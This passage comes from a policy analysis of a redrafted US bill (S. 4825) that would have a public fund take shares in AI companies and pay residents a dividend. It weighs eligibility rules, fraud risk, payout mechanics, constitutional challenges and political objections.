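### Attacking the recipients' side

An outsider needs only one public record to qualify, and some records are easy to get. If 10 million people who live elsewhere got one, each payment from a total of $250 billion would fall from $735 to $714. Each resident would lose $21, whereas a resident wrongly excluded by a stricter test would lose the full $735. This difference is the main argument for an inclusive test. The argument weakens as the payments grow, because more outsiders will try for $12,000 a year than for $735, and AI systems could file the claims for them. The list of records would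 then have to favor facts that are hard to fake, such as a child's attendance at school or an in-person visit to a doctor.

The presumption doesn't help people who appear in no records, such as some homeless people. They would need another way to qualify, perhaps through a sworn statement from someone who knows them. It also doesn't stop organizers from taking the money from people who qualify, as happened at Idena. Voiding the sale of future payments removes the organizers' legal claim, but they can still control the recipient's bank account.

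Including everyone who lives in the country means including people without legal status. Congress would probably refuse to do that, and it has wide power to restrict federal benefits to citizens and long-term residents. Each restriction would require another document that an eligible person might fail to produce.

Paragraph (b) also conflicts with the bill's rule against forced sales. If the fund must pay out 5 percent of its value and receives half a percent in dividends, it has to sell shares, and the public's half of the companies gradually shrinks. Legislators have to choose between steady payments and a permanent stake, or require the companies to pay dividends. They would also have to take the valuation away from the Treasury. Under the bill, Treasury officials may use any "reasonable valuation method" for companies whose shares don't trade, and a government that wanted to pay less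 could choose a method that produces a low value.

The words "shall pay" matter because the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that the government owed health insurers about $12 billion under a law with that wording, although Congress had never appropriated the money. A beneficiary could rely on that decision, which puts them in a stronger position than Alaskans when a governor vetoes part of the dividend. Congress could still repeal the paragraph for future years.

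### Constitutional and political objections

The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge S. 4825 as unconstitutional, and the redraft would be open to the same challenge. The Constitution forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. Taxes don't normally count as takings, but this one resembles a seizure because companies can pay it only in shares. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to compensate raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw the same objection to a state acquiring AI shares.

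A second problem is that the Constitution requires "direct" taxes, other than income taxes, to be divided among the states in proportion to their populations. Sanders's drafters call the charge an excise on AI activity, probably to help avoid this requirement. In 1911 the court upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation, measured by income. Opponents will argue that taking half of a company is a tax on owning it, whatever the label. Letting companies pay the same value in cash would make the charge look more like an ordinary tax, but somebody would have to value each company, and the owners would have an incentive to argue for a low figure.

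The right to sue is more legally secure, because a person who is owed a definite sum has a concrete injury. The commission is more open to legal challenge, because the bill allows the president to remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials in this way.

Some critics object to public ownership itself. American Action Forum warns that government directors with the same goals on the boards of competing companies could lead those companies to coordinate, even though the bill forbids it. Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who argues that a government can't regulate companies neutrally when it owns part of them. The redraft makes DeHaven's problem worse, because once every household receives a payment that depends on the value of AI companies, voters have a reason to oppose any safety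 rule that might lower it. A levy on revenue would have a similar but weaker effect.

Officials might also apply the test of purpose to claimants. Paragraph (c) forbids this, but an agency under pressure to save money could try to do the same thing through paragraph (b), by asking whether someone who appears in the records "really" lived in the country. That would be expensive, because the agency would have to convince an independent judge and keep paying in the meantime. It would be easier to persuade Congress to delete the words in paragraph (c) that protect claimants. In the Netherlands, a single fraud ring was enough to turn politicians against lenient checks, and a similar fraud would sooner or later occur under a redraft like this one.
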